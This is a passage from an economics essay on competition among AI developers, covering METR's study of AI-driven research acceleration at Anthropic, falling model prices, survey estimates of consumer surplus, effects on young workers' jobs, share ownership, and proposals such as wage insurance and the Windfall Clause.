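Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hugging Face runs the main website for downloading open-weight models. Nvidia has good reason to keep the site open, because people who download models need chips to run them, but it could favour models that run best on its own chips. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to block deals in advance. If a court undoes a merger later, the buyer has already learned the other company's secrets.

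### Could AI research let one developer pull away?

Korinek and Vipra share Buterin's worry that a small lead could widen once AI helps to build better AI. Search engines and social networks had no such route to monopoly. A lead can widen this way only as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

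The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up with its rivals.

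METR did not assess OpenAI or Google in the same way, so its study cannot show whether Anthropic is gaining on them. If every leading developer has sped up equally, none of them is pulling ahead of the others, but all of them could be leaving behind developers with fewer chips and weaker internal models.

A steady lag in time could hide a widening gap in capability. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, it could handle tasks about three times as long. But by Mozilla's figures, open models have been catching up on this measure, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months.

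Public releases may understate the leader's advantage, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much easier to see once METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. If developers kept their best models for their own research, customers might see a close race while the leader moved further ahead.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with changes "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could copy what it has learned. Korinek and Vipra suggest governments could require developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. That would make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead, but it would also speed up everyone else, which many longtermists most want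 to avoid. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge the conflict and say competition may have to give way if AI becomes dangerous enough.

### The data that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is inside the companies:

- **Unreleased models.** Outside evaluators could run the same private tests on the best internal model at each leading developer every few months. Accelerationists would have a much stronger case if the gaps stayed small. A leader whose internal models were a year ahead would be a serious problem even if its public ones were not.
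- **Research speed.** METR's study would be far more useful if other developers allowed the same access, including at least one that makes open-weight models. A speed-up of two times at every developer would have very different consequences from two times at one and 1.2 at the rest.
- **Prices after rivals catch up.** If a developer has to drop its premium within a few months of losing its technical lead, customers are paying for quality. If it keeps both the premium and the customers, it has market power.
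- **Profit from each generation of models.** The second- and third-placed developers need to earn back what they spend on training before the next model replaces the current one. If they repeatedly fail to do so, they are relying on investors' patience, and the number of developers could fall quickly when that runs out.

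## How much of the gain reaches users

Competition between developers helps the public only if users get more for their money. Prices are falling very fast, which supports the accelerationists' case. However, much of the fall comes from better chips and algorithms, and it is harder to show how much worse off users would have been with fewer developers.

### How fast prices are falling

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess over three years. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months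 later, an OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first appears, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove the premium.

Most customers save much less than this. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared posted prices with estimated capability for 500 models and found that the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Epoch AI's figure follows the cheapest model at a given score, while Zhu's covers the full range on sale, including expensive models. Zhu found no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also could not establish from the data that the price of a completed task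 had fallen, since a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them.

Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, so customers gain mainly by switching to newer models. A company that spends $10,000 a month on a model would pay about $9,300 a month for the same model a year later. If benchmark scores captured everything it needed, it could switch to a model of equal quality for about $6,000 on Zhu's estimate, or about $770 on Epoch AI's.

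Many businesses use the savings to buy better models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and on Microsoft's cloud. In a later version of the paper, quoted in asator's newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

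Anyone who always wants the best model may pay more each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on three benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because models had grown larger and reasoned more before answering.

### What competition contributed

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate competition's effect on prices from technology's. Companies that host the same open-weight model compete with each other, so they should sell it at close to cost. Its price should then fall only when chips or algorithms improve. Closed models can also become cheaper because their developers accept lower profit margins. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference gives a rough measure of competition's effect on margins.

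| Yearly fall in price | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Due to better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Due to better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The last three rows multiply to give the first, apart from rounding. Competition explains about 9% of the fall for science and 37% for mathematics, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimates are uncertain enough that competition's true effect on margins could be zero.

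Lower margins also cannot keep prices falling for long because, as *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out, their effect ends once prices reach the competitive level. If serving a model costs a quarter of its price, the developer can cut the price at most fourfold before losing money on each sale. A 13-fold fall in price every year therefore has to come almost entirely from better technology.

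But this calculation understates how much competition benefits users, because competition also affects who keeps the savings from better technology. Suppose the cost of serving a unit of AI falls from $10 to $1, and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $20. Developers in close competition would cut the price from $10 to $1, while a monopolist maximising its profit would cut it only from $15 to $10.50. The price therefore falls by 90% under competition and 30% under monopoly. Competition may also have produced some of the better algorithms, since developers need them to keep up with their rivals.

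Sales data suggest that this pressure is real. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models sold through OpenRouter each week from 2024 to 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took four-fifths of the lost share. Developers mostly compete by releasing better models. Price cuts explained almost none of the lost share, and developers changed a closed model's posted price in fewer than 5% of months.

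OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a single setting, so they probably benefit more than most. A hospital that has spent months checking one model for a particular task will switch much more slowly. OpenRouter's market was also growing so quickly that a frontier model still on sale after a year typically earned only 8% less than before, despite losing nearly all its market share.

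Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue put the saving at 87%, according to MIT Sloan, and found that open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance on release. Closed models still handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in their data, but by June 2026 open models handled 69%, according to the investor Tunguz.

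If a closed model costs $10 and a comparable open one costs $1, some of the $9 difference may be markup. Several hosts sell the same open models, so the lowest price is a reasonable guide to what those models cost to run. But the closed model may cost more to run, and its price has to help repay the cost of training, which the host of an open model doesn't have to pay. The closed model may also be better in ways that benchmarks miss. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found signs that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices.

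Competition from open models probably helps buyers in the middle of the market most. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a closed developer facing a cheap open rival. The developer does best by cutting its mid-range prices, because the customers who value AI most will stay with its premium models anyway. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. Closed models with middling science scores suddenly became much cheaper, while open models with similar scores did not, which suggests that competition was responsible. Premium models remain expensive. *Commodifying thinking* lists Claude Fable at $50 per million output tokens, ten times the price of the weaker Haiku 4.5.

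Some of today's low prices may also be temporary. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr noted that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices comes from their subsidy.

### Measuring the value of a free chatbot

Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from how much people buy at different prices. That doesn't work for a free chatbot, so they can instead ask people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Each person gets one randomly chosen offer, and the share who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve. The area under the curve is the average surplus.

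In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main companies, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Their survey asked users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for one month. The slides for Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, give these results:

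| Payment offered | Share who would give up AI for it |
| --- | --- |
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

The average was $98 a month. Across 82.3 million users, that comes to $97 billion a year, or about 93% of surplus and revenue combined.

Plotting the share who refused each offer and joining the points with straight lines also gives an average of about $98. Nearly half of users would have given up AI for a dollar. Half of the average comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, so the estimate depends heavily on a minority who say they value AI very highly.

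The year of the estimate is also uncertain. The slides date the survey to the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same $98 average for July 2025 and reports a median value of only 52 cents from a smaller survey in December 2024. If the $98 dates from 2025, the surplus for 2024 was probably well below $97 billion.

The 2026 paper repeated the exercise in March with about 1,900 users and offers of up to $500. The average value per user rose to $124.50 a month, which implies a surplus of $172 billion a year for 115 million users aged 18 to 64. The latest figure, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

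The median user in March valued AI at only about $11. If every user had valued it at that amount, the total would have been $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The gains so far are large, but much of the total goes to a small group of enthusiasts.

The estimate could be too low or too high. People don't always act as they say they would in a hypothetical survey. In earlier research on Facebook, Collis found that people demanded 3.5 times as much when the offer was real. Offers were also capped at $500, which 12% of users refused. If those users would have needed $1,000, the average would rise by $60 and the total would be about $255 billion. But people often want more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so measuring surplus by willingness to pay would probably give a lower figure.

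The comparison with revenue is less secure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. But almost half the people they surveyed use AI for work, and business customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue. If we instead use the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, users' share of July's surplus plus revenue falls to 64%. That figure is probably too low, because it counts worldwide revenue but only American surplus, and leaves out what businesses gain. Revenue also overstates what developers gain, because it doesn't subtract their costs. While developers lose money, investors cover the losses, and users and suppliers together get more than the whole net gain.

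The survey's main limitation for the debate over competition is that it asked people to give up every AI tool at once, so it measures the value of having AI at all. A monopolist with a good free chatbot could also create a large surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find that people who use several tools don't value AI significantly more than people who use one, which may mean that the tools are close substitutes. If so, a developer that raised its prices would lose many customers as long as it had rivals.

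### Does more use lead to more output?

Programming is a good place to look for real output, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per programmer did double, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. This is encouraging, but programmers could have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller changes, and code that is never reversed may still not be useful.

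Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks could explain much of the gap. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The remaining 64% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes about 77% of the original time and releases rise by 30%. Much larger gains would then require AI to speed up design, review and testing too. Download figures suggest that users' limited time for new software is a further problem, though these figures leave out programs that companies write for themselves.

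The effect on the whole economy is still hard to see. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. This is money spent on producing AI, so it is a poor measure of what users gain. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Official statistics may also miss some of this production. Epoch AI calculated in August that they understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by companies such as Nvidia that design chips but do not make them.

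The forecasts that Collis collected range from 0.07 to 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projected, from limited early data, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the estimate may well be too low.

Low GDP figures don't disprove the survey results, because GDP mostly leaves out the value of free products. July's $183 billion is about 0.6% of US GDP. But survey and GDP gains can overlap, so they shouldn't simply be added together. If a free chatbot helps someone do paid work faster, the benefit may appear first in a survey and later in GDP. When a business saves money with AI, its customers benefit only if competition in its own market makes it lower its prices.

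### Who has access

People who don't use AI get none of this surplus directly. The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 48% in early 2025 to 56% late that year, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Three-quarters of the users in their March 2026 survey had no paid subscription, so free versions matter a lot.

Among users, higher income was only weakly associated with valuing AI more, and a college degree made no significant difference. Regular users valued it at about $37 a month more than infrequent users. This suggests that poorer Americans can benefit about as much as richer ones once they use AI often. The survey covered only current users, so it doesn't show how many people never start using AI.

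The differences between countries are much larger. The share of people who use AI ranges from probably under 10% to more than half. Falling prices don't help someone without a reliable internet connection. Paid access is also much harder to afford in poor countries, since a $20 monthly subscription costs 12% of an income of $2,000 a year but only 0.3% of an income of $80,000.

Some evidence suggests that poorer countries will benefit once people get online. Collis and co-authors studied ten digital services in several countries and found that the value users placed on them rose by only 0.68% for each 1% increase in GDP per person. Relative to income, the services were therefore worth more to users in poorer countries. AI might follow the same pattern if it works well in local languages.

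Open-weight models also spread access over time. The best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Anyone with such a computer can use them without a subscription. But the newest abilities may be the most valuable in competitive work. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to these abilities could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets if frontier costs keep rising.

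### Harms that users do not count

All these estimates assume that people know what they are getting. Suppose someone values a chatbot's financial advice at $50 a month, but the advice carries a 1% monthly chance of a $2,000 mistake. If they don't know about the risk, a survey will record a surplus of $50 when the real value is $30. Competition won't correct this if every developer's customers are equally unaware.

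Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out effects such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise. They also leave out harm to other people, including victims of fraud or hacking that AI makes easier.

The survey can also overstate the benefit of AI when people use it to keep up with each other. A student might demand $200 to give up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs, mainly for fear of getting worse marks, but only $20 if the whole class gave it up. Adding up the answers of 100 such students would give a surplus of $20,000, although the class would lose only $2,000 without AI. The survey can't separate the value of keeping up from ordinary usefulness, because it asks each person to give up AI alone.

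Price estimates can similarly exaggerate the gains. If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its score will overstate its ability, and the price of a given level of ability will appear to have fallen more than it has. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of nine benchmarks. Excluding those six reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices from about 40% to 29% under Zhu's main method, though with a wide margin of error, and reduced it by more under two other methods.

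### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could reveal the most about their markups by telling auditors what each model costs to run. If a closed model sells for ten times the price of an open one but costs eight times as much to run, competition is already working fairly well. If it costs only twice as much to run, users are paying a large premium, though it would still be unclear how much of that is needed to cover the cost of training.

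Changes in the number of rivals would better test the effect of competition. If tighter US chip controls delayed the next Chinese open-weight models, researchers could check whether American developers slowed their price cuts for mid-range models while leaving premium prices alone. The researchers would also have to account for any change in chip costs over the same period.

In a survey, researchers could offer some people real money to give up one chatbot and others money to give up all of them. If people would give up one for a small payment but all of them only for a large one, that would mean AI is valuable and rival chatbots are good substitutes. Researchers could ask a third group how much they would accept if their classmates or colleagues gave up AI too, which would show how much of the surplus comes from keeping up with others.

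Researchers could give AI tools to randomly chosen companies some months before others, then track each company's finished products, prices and profits as well as the amount of code it writes. If the companies with early access produced more or charged less, their customers would be gaining. If only their profits rose, most of the benefit would be going to their owners.

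## How the gains divide among workers, owners and countries

Cheaper AI helps people as customers, but most people live mainly on wages. Perfect competition among developers would pass every cost saving on to customers, but it might also encourage employers to buy AI instead of hiring people. If a monopolist charged $15 for AI that does an hour's work, a business would keep paying people $12 an hour to do it. If competition cut the price to $5, the business would have good reason to replace them.

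### How prices and labour's share can fall together

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks that either people or capital, including machines and software, can do. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore the demand for people in the remaining tasks. Workers regain work when companies create new tasks that people do better than machines.

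Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. In this model, automation can increase output but always reduces labour's share, so total pay can rise or fall.

In the simplest version, the tasks run from *N* − 1 to *N*, capital does every task up to *I*, and each task takes a fixed share of spending. Labour's share is then

*N* − *I*

Automation raises *I*, and new tasks raise *N*.

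Suppose people do 60% of an industry's tasks for $20 an hour, and machines do the rest at $5 for the same amount of work. Under perfect competition, the price of a unit of output equals its cost, which in this model is 20^0.6 × 5^0.4, or $11.49. If AI then cuts the workers' share of tasks to 50%, the price falls by 13%, to $10. If customers still spend $1 million a year, workers' total pay falls from $600,000 to $500,000. Even at the lower price, that pay buys 4% less of the industry's output than before.

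The outcome for workers depends on how much cheaper the machine is:

| Machine's cost for an hour's worth of work | Fall in price | Labour's share | Change in what total pay buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $18 | 1% | 60% to 50% | −16% |
| $5 | 13% | 60% to 50% | −4% |
| $2 | 21% | 60% to 50% | +5% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, than about highly productive ones, because a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker displaces as many people as an excellent one but creates much less new demand. Competition between developers helps workers as a group by making each automated task cheaper, but it also makes more tasks worth automating, which displaces more workers.

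The example holds the hourly wage at $20, so workers lose hours rather than hourly pay. It also leaves out jobs in other industries. In American farming, labour's share fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-drawn machines spread. But production shifted towards factories, which used more labour, and total demand for workers rose.

New tasks for workers have not always offset the labour demand lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly in the later period, and growth in total pay per person fell from 2.5% to 1.33% a year. They infer these effects from changes in each industry's labour share and assume competitive markets. If companies gained market power and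 kept more of their income as profit, the method would wrongly count that as automation.

### When the winners can compensate the losers

If AI increases total output, the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) examines when such compensation would work.

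Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an ideal world in which people could buy insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. Most would insure against a technology that destroyed their wages, so the winners would later pay the losers under contract. Nobody can actually buy such a policy, partly because insurers can't write a contract about a technology nobody has invented yet. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that redistribution does what a perfect insurance market would have done, so people who believe in free markets have less reason to object to it than they think.

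Without insurance, whether owners can fully compensate workers for an innovation depends largely on how much redistribution costs. Suppose an innovation gives its owners $100 and costs workers $60. If taxes and administration waste 30 cents of every dollar taken, the government must take $86 to give workers $60, and the owners are still $14 better off. If half of every dollar is wasted, the government must take $120, which is more than the owners gained, so full compensation is impossible. It would then be in the workers' interest to oppose the innovation.

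Other market failures can make things worse. When farm productivity rose in the early twentieth century, crop prices collapsed. Many farmers could not afford to move to the cities, and they stopped buying factory goods, so urban workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

They also distinguish two ways innovation increases inequality. Innovators earn more than their costs, and new technology changes what employers will pay for different kinds of work. Perfect competition would remove the innovators' excess profits but not the change in wages. In the very long run, if companies could build unlimited machines to replace workers, the gains would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land. A government could tax land heavily without reducing its supply.

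It is unclear whether governments would redistribute the gains from advanced AI. During the industrial revolution, factory owners had reason to support public education because they needed skilled workers. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that owners of sufficiently capable machines would lose that reason and might use their wealth to resist redistribution.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Young people in jobs that AI can do have fared worst. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young people's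 employment in exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The details fit an AI explanation fairly well. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. But exposed occupations also employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces the estimate to 8 points, and the true gap could plausibly be zero. The adjustment for education may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap had also begun to open before ChatGPT was released, and Brynjolfsson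 and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on government records, also found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

The best causal evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which studied 5,414 large companies that stored their code on Microsoft's GitHub platform when it launched Copilot, an AI programming assistant, for businesses in January 2023. Companies found it easiest to buy Copilot when their GitHub contracts came up for review. They had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so the dates created nearly random differences in which companies adopted it early.

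A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting for one, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. For companies that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate a fall of 29%, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Departures did not rise. But Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the overall fall in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic conditions. They also can't tell whether the people these companies turned down found work elsewhere.

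Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% through the end of 2024. Employment of young people in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but employers that encouraged chatbots were not responsible for the fall. These findings seriously challenge the view that AI explains the whole American gap. But the Danish data end before programming agents became common, and a company that has not adopted AI might still hire less because it expects to adopt it.

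Studies of the whole economy also find little effect of AI on jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* finds that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not seem to be causing young graduates' difficulties. AI could still be hurting beginners without contradicting the Brookings result, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, that would be only about 1% of the jobs in the sample.

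The latest monthly US figures provide little evidence either way about AI's effect on workers. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the year, while the labour force shrank by 1 million. The number of people in work was therefore almost unchanged. Ageing and lower immigration could explain the smaller labour force even if AI had no effect. Hourly pay rose by 3%, less than inflation of 3.7%.

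Job advertisements are more suggestive. Entry-level postings on Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

Labour's share of American income fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The decline began in 2001, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve noted in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to an accounting change, in which business owners now report their pay as profit to save tax. AI can't have caused most of a decline that began two decades before ChatGPT, but it could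 push the share lower still.

### Who owns the companies

If more income goes to capital, people who own shares can make up for lower wages, but most people own very little. In 2025 the richest tenth of American households held about 87% of household-owned shares and share funds, and the poorer half held about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve.

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia makes about $261 billion a year in profit. If Americans owned the whole company in those proportions, that would come to about $40 per household in the poorer half and about $17,000 per household in the richest tenth. Foreign investors own some of Nvidia, so the true figures are lower. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, writes more generally that most Americans own too little to benefit.

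Ownership of the developers has been narrower still. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Private American companies sell shares mainly to institutions and to people who have a high income or are worth at least $1 million, excluding their home. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, months before its listing. New investment accounted for a small part of that sixfold rise. The rest was a gain for existing shareholders, which savers who had to wait for the listing missed.

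Some ordinary savers owned a little of Anthropic indirectly. Google, whose shares are in most pension funds, held about 14% of the company in early 2025. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested in Anthropic later that year.

A stock market listing lets anyone buy shares, and index funds eventually buy them on behalf of millions of savers. But the price already reflects the growth investors expect. In October 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A saver who bought at that price would double their money if the company reached $2 trillion. Someone who had invested at its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion would have more than six times their money, before allowing for new shares. If AI shares crashed, the savers who bought last would lose the most.

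Competition makes ownership less important. If rivals force a developer to sell at close to cost, its owners earn little and its customers benefit whether or not they own shares. Ownership currently matters most in the chip industry, where competition is weak.

### Where the money lands

The division of gains between countries may be harder to correct than the division within them, because a government can tax winners at home to compensate its own losers but can't tax winners who live abroad.

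Suppose someone in a poorer country with a 16% sales tax pays $20 a month, plus tax, for an American chatbot. The local government collects $3.20. If the developer makes $5 in profit on the subscription, the US government can collect at most $1.05 at its 21% corporate tax rate. The poorer country may therefore collect more tax than the US. But its own citizens pay that tax, while the rest of the profit goes to shareholders who mostly live elsewhere. Special taxes on foreign technology companies' local sales would take more from the developer, but President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that use them.

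Countries that supply the industry do better. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries that sell office work to richer ones are more exposed. The Philippines, for example, has about 1.8 million people working in call centres and similar businesses. Some economists hoped AI would help foreign workers compete by making it easier to work with distant colleagues. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot moved programming jobs to India. If anything, hiring slowed more there than at companies' headquarters.

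Open-weight models improve poorer countries' position as buyers. At the average business prices Menlo Ventures reported, a health ministry processing a trillion tokens a year would pay about $700,000 for closed models and $130,000 for open ones. A local company could host the model and adapt it to local languages, so some of the $130,000 would stay in the country as wages and taxable profit. The ministry could also keep using the model if a foreign government or developer cut off access.

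Whoever hosts an open model still has to buy chips, almost certainly foreign ones, and find reliable electricity. Cheap models also do not replace a lost export industry. When open models make customer service nearly free, a Philippine hospital saves money, but an American bank also saves money by no longer using a Philippine call centre, and the Philippines loses that export income.

### Ways to share the gains

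For moderate job losses, Amodei suggests wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

The employment studies suggest a gap in the first stage, because AI seems so far to have reduced hiring rather than increased layoffs. Wage insurance doesn't help a graduate who never got a first job, and rewarding companies for keeping their existing staff might make them even less willing to hire beginners. A subsidy for hiring young workers would fit the evidence better.

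Large-scale income support needs a broad tax. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. If the government took all of Nvidia's profit, it could pay each adult about $80 a month. The tax therefore has to draw on gains from AI across the whole economy, including those of banks and retailers that use it to cut their wage bills. Amodei expects fast growth to provide the tax base. That is plausible if AI is as powerful as he predicts, and fewer people should need the support if it is less powerful.

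Higher taxes on capital could discourage investment. Korinek and Stiglitz think this matters less for the biggest fortunes. They doubt that Bill Gates would have innovated much less if he had known the government would take half his returns above $10 billion. Higher taxes on capital may also be justified even if nobody needs compensation. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. This encourages companies to buy mediocre machines whose main benefit is a lower tax bill.

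Universal capital accounts, which Amodei also mentions, would give people shares instead of a monthly payment. In 2025 the US Congress created a small version, which puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If shares returned 7% a year after inflation, the money would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Accounts this small would not replace a wage, and they do nothing for adults who lose their jobs now.

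A government could instead hold shares and pay everyone a dividend. A 10% stake in Nvidia would entitle it to about $26 billion of profit a year, or a little under $100 for each American adult. But the government would then profit from companies it regulates, so it might protect them from rivals or relax their safety tests. Norway reduces this problem by spreading its oil fund across thousands of foreign companies.

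Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. This would not require a government. In one illustrative schedule, a company would pay nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output of about $120 trillion, a company with Nvidia's profits would owe only $1.4 billion.

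The clause would raise much more money from one giant developer than from several smaller ones. A single company with $12 trillion in profit would owe about $2.2 trillion, or $260 for each person in the world. Ten companies that shared the same profit equally would owe about $108 billion in total. The clause is attractive because it could send money to countries that have no power to tax the developer. But it relies on companies signing while they still expect it to cost them little, and then on courts enforcing it against what might be the richest company in history.

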